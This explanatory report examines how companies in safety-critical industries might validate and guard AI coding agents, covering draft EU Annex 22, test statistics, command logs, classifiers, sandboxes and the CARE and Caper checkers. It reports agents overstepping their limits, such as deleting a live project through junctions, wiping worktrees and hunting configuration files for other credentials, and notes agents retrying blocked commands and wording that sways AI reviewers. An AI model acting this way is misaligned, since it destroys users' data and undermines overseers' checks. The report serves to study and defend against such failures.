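Even with sampling off, outputs may differ between runs because of how computers round numbers. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the computer adds the first two numbers first, but 0.6 if it adds the last two first. AI providers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. The resulting error is tiny and usually harmless, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which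 one the model picks, and everything the model writes afterwards may then be different. A company that runs the model on its own hardware can use software that keeps the order fixed, though this makes the model somewhat slower. Customers of a shared service depend on the provider to do this.

An agent also reacts to what it reads, such as files, error messages, the date and the output of earlier commands. If the archive was nearly full in June, the agent may have skipped the comparison to save space. The model received a different input, so this is not strictly non-determinism, but the engineer who typed the same request both times will not see that the input differed. A company can remove this cause of variation in testing by restoring the same copy of the environment before each run, but not in real use, where the agent has to react to the current state of the system.

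Finally, the provider may have replaced the model between May and June. Updates to the harness or its standing instructions have a similar effect.

| Cause | Can the company remove it? |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | Yes, if the provider allows it |
| Rounding on shared hardware | Yes on its own hardware, otherwise only with the provider's help |
| Changes in what the agent reads | In testing, but not in use |
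| Change of model version | For a time, by using a fixed version until the provider withdraws it |

### Why identical outputs are not necessarily correct

An agent that occasionally deletes the originals without comparing them may do so every month once sampling is turned off.

Consistent errors can also be hard to notice. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes an AI tool that rated the risk of deviations, which are departures from a medicine maker's approved procedures. The tool rated every deviation from one packaging site as medium or low. It had learned from a site that made sterile products, so it relied on words such as "sterile", which were missing from the packaging site's deviations. Quality staff approved each rating because each looked reasonable by itself. They discovered the problem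 only when a periodic review compared several months of ratings.

Fixed outputs still help engineers reproduce a failure and check whether a change has corrected it. However, the engineers have to give the model exactly the same input, because even rewording "archive last month's logs" as "archive the logs from last month" can produce a different command.

Variation can help during testing. If an engineer runs the archiving task 20 times and the agent skips the comparison twice, the engineer has found a weakness that a single run with sampling off might not have revealed. A company that plans to turn sampling off in use should therefore also test with it on, or with many different wordings of each request.

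Drapeau points out that medicine makers already control plenty of variation. They validate biological tests whose results differ from run to run, and they employ people, who may reach different conclusions from the same information on different days. Companies manage this by training staff, setting procedures, monitoring results and making a named person accountable. The comparison is fair but limited, because a thousand copies of one agent can all make the same mistake in the same minute, while people work slowly and tend to make different mistakes from one another.

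### What happened to aviation's rule

The rule in DO-178B was hard to apply literally even to conventional tools. For example, a design tool might save the same diagram with its entries in a different order each time. Later FAA guidance let a company treat a tool as deterministic if the company could show that every output the tool might give for an input was correct. This allowance did not apply to tools that affected the final executable program.

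DO-178C's three criteria for tool qualification depend on what a tool's errors could do, not on whether the tool gives the same output twice. Pothon's list of DO-330 objectives for a tool's user doesn't include repeatability either.

DO-178C's more flexible approach to variation makes little practical difference to coding agents. It lets a company write requirements that leave room for variation. For example, the company might require an agent to write at least one test on each side of every limit on the rudder's movement, so two runs could choose different angles and both comply. But to qualify the agent, the company would have to show in advance that every future run will comply, and nobody knows how to do that for a language model. It could instead check the tests after each run, but if it verifies the output fully, it does not need to qualify the agent.

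### The draft EU rules for medicines

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of rules for making medicines of consistent quality. In July 2025 the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which inspectorates in many countries coordinate their rules, published *Annex 22*, a draft addition to the EU's GMP guidelines. *Annex 22* covers AI models in critical applications, which it defines as those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would supplement Annex 11, which covers computerised systems in general. Drapeau notes that it would also matter outside Europe, because companies that export medicines to the EU have to meet EU GMP wherever they operate.

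The draft covers only deterministic models that are static, meaning they do not keep learning during use. Other models, including all large language models, "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Companies may use language models for non-critical work if qualified staff are responsible for ensuring the outputs suit the intended use.

The draft does not use the word "agent", but its exclusion clearly covers an agent built on a language model. The freezer records are evidence that the vaccine is fit for use, so moving them affects data integrity and is critical. Under the draft, the plant could not give this job to an agent, even if a person approved every command. It could have an agent summarise feedback from a training course, as long as a qualified person was responsible for the summary.

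The draft does not address the case where an agent writes a script and the company then reviews, validates and runs it without any AI. Annex 11 would apply to the script because it is an ordinary program. The exclusion arguably would not apply, since no model would be operating in the manufacturing process.

Determinism is a poor test of which models are safe. A language model that runs on the plant's own hardware, with sampling off and the order of calculations fixed, could satisfy the draft's definition of a deterministic model, and the draft would still exclude it by name. Drapeau identifies other parts of the draft that language models would struggle to meet:

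- **Independent test data.** A company must not test a model on data used to develop it, but it usually cannot inspect what a provider used for training.
- **Explanations.** The company should record which features of the data led to a decision. A language model's account of its own reasons is only more generated text.
- **Confidence.** A model should be able to mark a case as "undecided" if its confidence is very low. A language model can give a high probability to text that is completely wrong.
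- **Configuration control.** The company has to control changes to the model, but a provider may change a hosted model on its own schedule.

Drapeau calls the independence of test data "unprovable", which is too strong. The draft allows a company to collect test data after the model's training has finished, so the vaccine plant could create folders and records after the provider releases the model and test an agent on them. The other three problems are more serious, and turning off sampling solves none of them.

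### Human review under the draft

If a model only provides input to a person's decision, the draft allows the company to test the model less. The company must then describe the person's responsibility as part of the intended use, monitor their training and performance as it would for any other manual process, and keep records of their review. If the process is critical or the model was lightly tested, the person may have to review every output.

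Bhandari considers the human side of this trade harder, because most companies have much more practice testing software than showing that people review consistently. Drapeau suggests testing reviewers on specific mistakes, such as a fabricated reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. A company could test a reviewer of agent commands by including a few harmful commands in a practice session and counting how many the reviewer catches.

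The draft also requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. This is hard to check because most organisations have never measured how often their staff make mistakes. A plant that wants to replace a database administrator with an agent would first need to know how often administrators damage records, which may take years of incident reports to establish.

### The consultation and its aftermath

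The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025. The draft received about 1,300 comments, according to the European Medicines Agency's summary of a February 2026 meeting (EMA, 2026). At that meeting, industry associations asked for a more flexible approach that could allow language models in critical applications under a robust risk-based framework. The regulators took no position.

Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported from an industry conference in April that opposition to a categorical ban on particular technologies was one of the main themes of the comments. The EMA has taken this seriously. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the agency's working group of manufacturing inspectors, told O'Connell (2026), in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that the drafters would decide whether the text could move away from distinguishing deterministic from probabilistic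 models and focus instead on a model's impact on quality and patients and how companies can reduce the risks.

The EMA held a workshop on this on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Experts presented evidence on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed it in private on the second. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the web page for the event, lists the questions. Several concern guardrails, meaning controls that prevent, detect or contain a model's errors:

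- How reliably can guardrails do this, and what evidence would show that they work?
- How can they remain effective when the underlying model changes?
- Are there critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough?
- What are the risks if the guardrails run on systems outside the manufacturer's control?

EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists an industry association speaker for each of the six topics. The agency had also invited academics and regulators, but companies that want to use the technology evidently played a large part in presenting the case. Their comments show strong demand for a risk-based rule but are not evidence that guardrails work.

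Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online. In February the EMA expected to publish the final version by the end of the year, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting on 16 June give early 2027. The published draft excludes language models from critical work. Drapeau thinks regulators would not have organised such a workshop unless they were willing to reconsider that exclusion, which is plausible, but companies cannot rely on it.

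### What a clean test record can show

Under a risk-based rule, companies would need evidence of how often an agent fails. Suppose the vaccine plant tests its agent *n* times and sees no failures. If the agent's true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The plant can exclude a failure rate of *p* at 95% confidence if this probability is no more than 5%:

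(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so *n* must be at least about 3/*p*. The same arithmetic gave three million hours for software at SIL 1.

| Failure rate to exclude | Trials needed without a failure | Time at 5 minutes per trial, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 1 day |
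| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 10 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 15 weeks |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 29 years |

The plant can run many trials at once, so 3,000 are feasible if a program can check the results. Three million are feasible only for a large organisation running short tasks. For 99% confidence, the number of trials rises by about half, to 4.6/*p*. EL-Sayed gives the equivalent figure of 4.6 million hours for SIL 1.

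"95% confidence" means that an agent with a failure rate of *p* or worse would produce such a clean record at most 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance the agent is good enough. If the plant tried 20 configurations that each had a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, it could expect one of them to complete 3,000 trials without a failure by luck.

A single failure weakens the evidence enough that the plant would need about 4,700 trials to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If the plant corrects the agent's instructions after a failure, it must restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different configuration.

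Whether a rate of 1 harmful command in 1,000 is good enough depends on how many commands the agent runs. At that rate, an agent that runs 200 commands a day will run a harmful one about every five days. At 1 in a million, it would run one about every 14 years. Testing alone can therefore justify using an agent for a few low-risk tasks a week, but not for all-day work on systems where a single wrong command could injure someone.

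### The assumptions behind the numbers

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble the agent's real work, that the company notices every failure, and that the system stays the same. The first two assumptions are especially hard to meet with a coding agent.

Running one task 3,000 times shows how much sampling changes that task's result, but almost nothing about other tasks. Running 100 tasks 30 times each covers more tasks, but still provides less evidence than running 3,000 separate tasks, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials as *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *N* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number of runs per task, and *ρ* measures how alike runs of the same task are, from 0 to 1. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 194 independent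 ones. They rule out failure rates above about 1 in 65, rather than 1 in 1,000, if none of them fails. The plant can't calculate *ρ* from a test without failures, so it has to assume a value.

The test tasks must also resemble the real ones. This is manageable for an agent that only archives temperature records, since the plant can list the kinds of folders, file sizes and faults that occur. It is much harder for a general-purpose agent, because the plant cannot sample future requests. The draft Annex 22 would require test data to represent all common and rare variations in the intended use, with enough data for each subgroup to give adequate statistical confidence. If the agent has ten kinds of task and the plant wants to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for each, the plant needs 30,000 trials, 3,000 for each kind.

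Rare hazards are the biggest difficulty. Suppose the agent comes across a stray password in 1 task out of 500. A random test of 3,000 tasks will contain about six such cases. In the experiments by Kaya and colleagues, the small model used the password 20 times in 70. An agent that did so at the same rate would have about a 13% chance of using none of the six, because (50/70)<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.13. Its test record would then be perfect, even though it misuses more than a quarter of the passwords it finds. The plant should therefore add hazards to the test environment and count those trials separately.

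The lowest failure rate that clean trials can exclude is inversely proportional to the share of failures detected. If the program that checks the archive detects only half of the damaged files, 3,000 clean trials exclude a failure rate of 1 in 500 rather than 1 in 1,000.

### When the model changes

All these trials are evidence about one version of the system. Drapeau describes validation as a claim about continuity, since an earlier test is informative about later operation only if the system stays sufficiently similar. A new model breaks that continuity because nobody can say which behaviour has stayed the same.

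A new model may well be better on average but worse at a particular task. For example, a more capable model might work around an error that would have stopped the old one, and so reach a folder the old one never touched. Results from the old version are a reason to expect similar results from the new one, but they do not count towards the new version's 3,000 trials.

IEC 61508 and the draft Annex 22 both require companies to deal with such changes, but in different ways:

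| | IEC 61508, second edition | Draft Annex 22 |
|---|---|---|
| What the duty covers | Off-line support tools in classes T2 and T3 | The tested model, the system around it and the process that uses it |
| What triggers it | A new version of the tool | Any change to these, including to physical objects that the model uses as input |
| What the company does | Qualifies the new version, though it may reuse evidence if new faults are unlikely | Documents and evaluates the change, and fully justifies any decision not to retest |
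| What it controls | A record of the tool in the configuration baseline, the approved set of items for a release | The configuration of the model, with measures to detect unauthorised changes |

IEC 61508 is stricter about new versions, each of which needs qualification by default. The draft Annex 22 covers more kinds of change. If the vaccine plant bought new freezers that saved their records in another format, the draft would require the plant to evaluate the change even though the tool's version stayed the same. It would also require regular monitoring of the model's performance and of whether its inputs still match the intended use. The draft explicitly excludes language models, but a company could still combine the two sets of duties in its own procedure by retesting after every model update and evaluating every other change.

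Neither duty helps if the company does not know that the service has changed. Drapeau warns that the provider of a hosted model may change the weights, the built-in instructions, the safety filters or the supporting infrastructure. The company should therefore choose a service that offers fixed, dated versions, with a contract that requires advance notice of changes and withdrawals. It should also decide what to do if the provider withdraws a version before the plant has finished testing its replacement. Going back to manual work for a few weeks may be inconvenient but is better than switching to an untested model.

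A company can also run a small set of fixed tasks every day to detect unannounced changes. Because the wording of the outputs may vary even when the model has not changed, the company should compare the number of failures rather than the text. This detects only large changes. If an update raises the failure rate from almost zero to 5%, a daily set of 100 tasks has a 99% chance of showing at least one failure that day. If the rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the chance is less than 10%.

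Repeating the full test is less work than doing it the first time, because the company already has the tasks, the test environment and the checking program. With 100 copies running in parallel, 3,000 five-minute trials take two and a half hours. But if engineers keep adjusting the agent's instructions until it passes the same 3,000 tasks, the results will eventually reflect how well it fits those tasks more than how well it does the real work. Some of the tasks should therefore be new in each round. The draft Annex 22 would require a company to record which data it has used for testing, when, and how many times.

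Reviewers of the agent's work may also need retesting. Drapeau argues that a reviewer is qualified only for a particular system, version and use. A reviewer who has learned that the old model tends to forget the comparison step may check carefully for that and miss a mistake that only the new model makes.

### What a command log has to contain

When the plant discovers the damaged record, it cannot find out what happened by giving the agent the June request again, because the agent may issue a different command. It needs a log of what the agent actually did. Scilife, which sells quality-management software, notes that even with a deterministic model, reconstruction depends on keeping the input, output, model version, configuration and audit trail. An agent's log also has to show what each command did and who allowed it:

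| What to record | What it should include |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact identifier that the provider's service returned, not just the product name |
| Harness version | The version of the program and of any connected tools |
| Settings | Temperature, permissions and standing instructions |
| Input | Everything the model received before it proposed the command, in the form in which it received it |
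| Command | The exact text that ran, with the time, the account, the machine and the folder |
| Result | The output, any error code and what changed, such as the number of files deleted |
| Approver | The person or automatic rule that allowed the command, and what the person saw when approving it |

The input is the entry companies are most likely to get wrong. Saving the engineer's request is not enough, because the harness adds to, cuts and summarises what the model receives. If the comparison failed in June but the harness cut the error message from a long output, only the shortened output would explain why the agent then deleted the originals.

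The harness should log each command before running it and add the result afterwards. Otherwise, a command that crashes the machine may go unrecorded. The log should be stored where the agent can't change it, which is a legal requirement for some medical device records.

Full inputs can contain passwords or patient data, so the company has to restrict who can read the log and should have the harness remove passwords before saving anything. The inputs can also take up a lot of space, because an agent may send the same files to the model hundreds of times in one session. The harness can save each version of a file once and, each time the agent reads it again, record only its checksum, a short code calculated from the contents.

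## Checking a command before it runs

A command log helps a company find out what went wrong, but only after the damage is done. Coding agents also have safeguards that act before or while a command runs. How well these work depends largely on the information they receive, and the command's text alone is often not enough.

### The 48,000-file deletion

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The only first-hand account is a Reddit post, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that it has since been deleted. Nobody has independently confirmed how many files the developer lost, but the account is detailed and technically plausible.

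InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) describes an AI agent's work on a project that analysed historical data on stock options. The developer told the agent to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last required the agent to rebuild the "mirror", a copy of the project used for testing.

Antipov (2026) reports in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror. The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk. The script followed these links to the live project and deleted what it found there. Of the 55,550 files it deleted, only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. It also damaged the project's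 Git history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. The script had finished by the time the agent told the developer that it had broken something.

An engineer asked to approve this script would probably have said yes, because the task called for deleting the old mirror. Even someone who read the code carefully might have missed the danger, because it came from links on the disk, and the command's text would not have shown where they led.

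Other companies' agents have made similar mistakes. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user of OpenAI's Codex reported losing about 240 GB from a drive where they had redirected standard folders such as Downloads.

### Permission lists and restricted credentials

The main safeguards examine different things:

| Safeguard | What it examines | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted commands | The command's text | Whether the command can run without approval |
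| Restricted credentials | The account or token behind a request | Whether the database, file system or service carries out the request |
| Human approval | The command's text and the agent's explanation | Whether the command can run |
| Automatic classifier | The command, often with part of the conversation | Whether the command can run |
| Sandbox | Each attempt to open a file or a connection | Whether that attempt succeeds |
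| Trial run | The command's effects on a copy of the system | Whether to let the effects stand |

A list of permitted commands works well for commands that can do only one thing, such as showing the files in a folder, but badly for commands that start other programs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which programmers use to remove temporary files before rebuilding a program. What it deletes depends on a project file called the Makefile. It may delete only the build folder in one project but the source code and its Git history in another, and a company that permits the command permits both.

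Users also tend to write rules that are too broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule permitting some shell commands, that 5% permitted every command, and that another 43% permitted anything run through an interpreter such as Python. Permitting an interpreter is almost as broad as permitting every command, since a Python script can delete any file that its user can. A safety-critical company should therefore permit specific versions of named scripts, not whole languages, and someone other than the engineer who uses the agent should maintain the list of permitted scripts.

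Restricted credentials limit what a command can do, however anyone interprets it. If the agent that rebuilt the mirror had used an account that could only read the live project, Windows would have blocked the deletion of the live files, because it checks permissions on the real file and not just on the link.

This safeguard fails if the credential allows more than the task needs, as at PocketOS, or if the agent finds another credential. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a log-in error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. In another incident at Anthropic, an agent that was supposed to set up read-only access to billing data tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. Companies should therefore not let agents issue or change credentials. Restricted credentials also do not prevent mistakes within their limits. For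 example, an agent that may delete expired test records can usually delete current ones in the same table.

### Human approval

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but this alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. Anthropic got better evidence from a controlled study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work with an agent. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in only 13.6% of sessions. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

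The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer in a factory. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that automatic approval works. A trained reviewer might do much better. But the decline within a session should concern any company whose procedure has one engineer approving commands all day. The study used commands that looked dangerous, so people would probably do even worse with a script like the one that deleted the mirror.

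In *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees*, Gaubert (2026) describes asking Claude Code to remove one outdated working copy of a project and approving the clean-up it suggested without checking it properly. Thirty seconds later, all 29 active working copies were gone, along with every change not yet saved in Git.

People seem to pay more attention to decisions they can understand. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. A company could therefore have an engineer approve a plan, such as "rebuild the mirror and change nothing outside it", and use a sandbox to block changes outside the mirror.

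### Automatic classifiers

Anthropic's classifier is a language model that replaces the human approver. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's comments, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the output of earlier commands, where malicious text could influence it. A quick first stage outputs only yes or no, and a second stage reasons about the commands the first one flags.

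In Anthropic's tests on real actions, the two stages blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for its employees and missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

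A classifier like this has little information about the state of the disk. It would have received the script that deleted the mirror, because the agent wrote it, but not necessarily anything about the 614 junctions. Anthropic has since given the classifier some information of this kind, such as Git's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work in Git. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

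### Sandboxes and trial runs

A sandbox enforces its limits when a command tries to do something, so misleading command text makes no difference. If the sandbox had exposed only the mirror, the script could not have followed the links into the live project. But a sandbox doesn't protect what is inside it, so an agent that needs to edit a project can usually delete it too. Sandboxes also take work to maintain, because each new tool or connection needs its own settings, and engineers in a hurry may turn the sandbox off. Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, a Linux environment that runs inside Windows.

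In a trial run, the company runs the command on a copy and checks the result before accepting it. The copy has to include everything the command might affect. A trial on a copy of the mirror without the live project would have shown only the 7,332 expected deletions. The copy also has to be properly isolated. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports on a developer who evidently lacked such isolation.

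None of these safeguards establishes that the code an agent writes is correct, which is the job of checks on the finished code.

### CARE: rules first, then a language model

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a program that checks each shell command without running it:

1. It rewrites the command in a standard form.
2. It gives the command four scores from 0 to 1, for the kind of command, the files it would affect, any match with 139 known risky patterns, and its structure.
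3. It combines the scores, giving the first three a weight of 0.3 each and the last a weight of 0.1.
4. It allows the command if the total is below 0.15 and blocks it if the total is 0.35 or more.
5. In between, it blocks the command if one piece of evidence is especially strong, such as an attempt to write to a protected folder. Otherwise it asks a language model, which has to block the command if unsure.

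For example, a command of a fairly risky kind might score 0.6 for its kind and 0 for everything else. Its total is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so it goes to the language model.

The main test used 220 dangerous commands and 329 safe ones. CARE caught 75.91% of the dangerous commands and blocked three of the safe ones (0.91%). It called the language model for only 23 of the 549 commands, so the average delay was 2.32 milliseconds. The rules alone caught the same share of dangerous commands in 0.34 milliseconds but blocked six safe ones.

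Almost all the dangerous commands came from collections of attack techniques, so CARE might catch a quite different share of ordinary mistakes. It also doesn't receive the user's request, so if an agent tries to delete a folder in its own workspace, CARE can't check whether it's the one the user meant. On three other sets of commands, CARE needlessly blocked between 8% and 13% of the safe ones.

### Caper: run the command, then decide

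Caper, the system that Wu and colleagues built, addresses the `make clean` problem by running the command before deciding whether to allow it. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with no network access. Caper takes a snapshot of the container, runs the command, and produces a short report of the files that changed, any attempts to connect to the network, any reading of password files, and the command's output. A language model separate from the agent compares this report with the user's task. If the model allows the command, the changes stay, but if it blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason so that it can try something safer.

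In one test, a user asked for a routine database update, but the command for it also deleted three tables. Claude Code's classifier allowed it. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, so Caper blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the update.

Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems on two sets of tasks. The first, SABER, contains 682 reasonable-looking development tasks that can lead to harm such as lost data or a leaked password. Without any check, 19.7% of these tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with the existing systems and 6.7% with Caper.

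The second set, YoloFS-Ext, contains 102 tasks in which a tool does what the user wants but also deletes or overwrites another file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with the other systems. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and the equivalent command in only one of the 102 safe versions. CARE blocked 2% of the commands in each group, which is understandable because the commands were identical.

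The report of observed effects was especially good at preventing needless blocks. When the same language model decided without it, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When the model predicted the effects first, harm fell to 3.9%, but needless blocks did not fall.

Caper is much slower than CARE. The language model typically takes 3.2 seconds to check a command, and the snapshot and recording add about half a second if the command is allowed. This adds about 12 minutes to a session of 200 commands, which is acceptable for most work in regulated industries, where a review can take days. Caper also makes the agent somewhat less useful. On SABER, the agent safely completed 48.6% of the tasks with Caper and 57.4% without any check.

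The results on YoloFS-Ext may be somewhat inflated, because the team designed those tasks itself and the hidden harm was always a deleted or overwritten file. More fundamentally, Caper can only undo changes inside the container, so it cannot try out a command that changes a remote database unless the company puts a copy of that database in the container.

### Missed commands and needless blocks

Any check that relies on judgement can miss dangerous commands and block safe ones, and making it stricter usually reduces the first error at the cost of the second. Suppose a company's agents run 2,000 commands a day, of which 2 are dangerous. With CARE's rates from its main test, the company can expect:

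- missed dangerous commands: 2 × (1 − 0.7591) ≈ 0.48 a day, or about one every two days
- needless blocks: 1,998 × 0.0091 ≈ 18 a day

The same calculation for other checks and settings gives:

| Check | Dangerous commands missed per day | Safe commands blocked per day |
|---|---|---|
| CARE | 0.48 | 18 |
| CARE, rules only | 0.48 | 36 |
| CARE, rules only, blocking from a score of 0.10 | 0.06 | 462 |
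| Anthropic's classifier, first stage only | 0.13 | 170 |
| Anthropic's classifier, both stages | 0.34 | 8 |
| Caper | 0.31 | 20 |

The rates in the table come from different tests, so they don't support a ranking of the three systems. Caper's figure of 20 needless blocks rests on a single blocked twin, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to about 100. Comparing settings of the same system is more informative. With its threshold lowered from 0.15 to 0.10, CARE misses a dangerous command only about once every 16 days but blocks 462 safe commands a day. Reviewing those blocks at one minute each would be a full-time job for an engineer, and the study of paid testers suggests that the engineer would soon stop paying attention.

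CARE would block about 18 safe commands a day and 1.5 dangerous ones. Even with a low error rate, 12 out of 13 blocks would be needless, because dangerous commands are so rare in this example. Liu and colleagues do a similar calculation for agents whose commands are dangerous 1% of the time, ten times the rate here. CARE would then block about 90 safe commands for every 76 dangerous ones.

Needless blocks are less disruptive if they go back to the agent instead of to a person. Caper and Anthropic's classifier both send blocks back to the agent, which often finds another way to do the task. But an agent that keeps trying variations of a dangerous command has more chances to get one through. If each attempt independently had a 24% chance of getting through, there would be a 56% chance that at least one of three attempts did. Claude Code therefore stops relying on the classifier after three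 blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and asks the user instead.

### What a safety argument would need

In safety engineering, an interlock prevents a machine from doing something dangerous unless a specific condition is met. For example, a press will not close while its guard is open. A well-designed interlock for the press checks the guard directly with a switch, does not depend on the program that controls the press, and stops the press if the switch's wire breaks.

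Restricted credentials and sandboxes are a coding agent's closest equivalents to an interlock, because conventional software enforces a precise condition, such as "this account cannot write to the live project". Classifiers are much less like an interlock. Even SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, requires a rarely used safety function to work more than 90% of the times it is needed. CARE caught 76% of dangerous commands in its main test, Caper blocked 84% on YoloFS-Ext, and Anthropic's classifier caught 83% or 89%, depending on the test. This comparison favours the classifiers, because two dangerous commands a day is too many to count as rare use.

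A safety argument is a reasoned case, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Before the company could rely on a check in this argument, it would need to specify exactly what the check does. "Blocks dangerous commands" is too vague to test, but an engineer could test "No program started by the agent can change a file outside the mirror, even through a link" by trying every kind of link. A classifier's behavior is hard to specify this precisely, so the company would have to specify a maximum miss rate for a defined set of hazards.

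The tests have to include enough of those hazards. By the 3/*p* rule for clean test records, a company needs about 30 dangerous test cases without a miss to rule out a miss rate of 1 in 10, and about 3,000 to rule out 1 in 1,000. The tests of Anthropic's classifier, Caper and CARE included 52, 102 and 220 dangerous cases respectively, far fewer than 3,000. The cases should resemble the company's own work and include accidents involving, for example, links to live data or production systems labelled as test systems. Tests based on accidents provide little evidence about deliberate misuse, and a determined person can sometimes evade these checks.

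The check should also be independent of the agent's model. At a minimum, the agent must not be able to change the check's settings, and using a different model for the check is safer. Liu and colleagues had a language model write 600 commands in response to harmful requests and tried them in a sandbox. With CARE's rules alone, 37% of the commands got through and ran successfully. When the same language model decided the unclear cases, 53% did. Liu and colleagues suggest the model may have allowed too many commands because it had written them. Wu and colleagues also tested a system that shows the agent what it has changed and relies on it to undo any damage. In 36 of the 102 dangerous tasks, the agent undid nothing, and 33 of those ended in harm.

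If the check itself fails, for example because the classifier's service is down or returns an unreadable answer, the command should not run. Stopping is not always enough, though. If an agent has moved half of a plant's batch records to a new database when the classifier stops responding, the rest will still be in the old one. The harness should then restore the last snapshot, or leave both databases locked until an engineer has dealt with them.

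## Verifying what the agent produced

When a company uses an unqualified agent under aviation's verified-output rule, its safety argument depends on how well it checks the agent's output.

Suppose an agent writes the function that stops a car's electric window from trapping a child's hand. A closing window must reverse when the force on its edge reaches 100 newtons. The agent could make various mistakes, and different checks are good at finding them:

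| Mistake in the agent's function | Check most likely to find it |
|---|---|
| Stores a reading of −1 in a variable that cannot hold negative numbers, so it becomes 255 | Coding-rule analysis |
| Ignores the sensor during the last 5 cm of travel | Testing |
| Crashes after a rare sequence of readings | Proof |
| Compares the raw sensor reading with 100, although each unit stands for 2 newtons | Review by someone who knows the sensor |

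The units mistake makes the window push twice as hard as it should before it reverses. The code looks tidy and never crashes, so most automated checks would miss the problem.

### Review

A reviewer who knows the sensor would probably notice the missing conversion given enough time, but agents produce more code to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reverted did not rise.

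This is encouraging, but with twice as many changes, the same revert rate still means twice as many reverts. Reverts are also a poor measure of safety, because developers only revert a change after somebody notices a problem. For example, a window that reverses at 200 newtons might go unnoticed until it closes on someone's hand.

A reviewer with ten hours a week for 20 pull requests can spend 30 minutes on each, but only 15 if the number doubles and the hours don't. A company can prevent this by limiting how many of an agent's pull requests may be open at once, so that the agent submits new ones only as fast as reviewers have time to check them.

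AI reviewers could do some of the verification. AdaCore's *Abstract Interpretation vs Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test in which a language model did well at reviewing a program of about 1,000 lines. AdaCore, which sells static analysis tools, expects much worse results on a million lines, especially for faults that involve several files. Models are improving quickly, so that limit may not last.

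The description of a change can influence an AI reviewer. *Generation and Verification* cites Mitropoulos and colleagues (2026), who found that the way a change is presented systematically sways automated security reviews. When they refined an attack's wording against a copy of the review system, the attack succeeded in every case they tested. A coding agent usually isn't trying to mislead the reviewer, but it often writes its own pull request description and can resubmit the change until it passes. A company can reduce this problem by giving the AI reviewer the code and the requirement without the agent's description.

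### Coding rules

Static analysis tools can automatically find many violations of coding standards such as MISRA C++, the C++ counterpart of MISRA C. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, asked the free versions of five chatbots for a program to calculate checksums. The request specified complete compliance with MISRA C++. None of the programs complied, although the longest had only 69 lines:

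| Chatbot | Violations |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 13 |
| ChatGPT | 18 |
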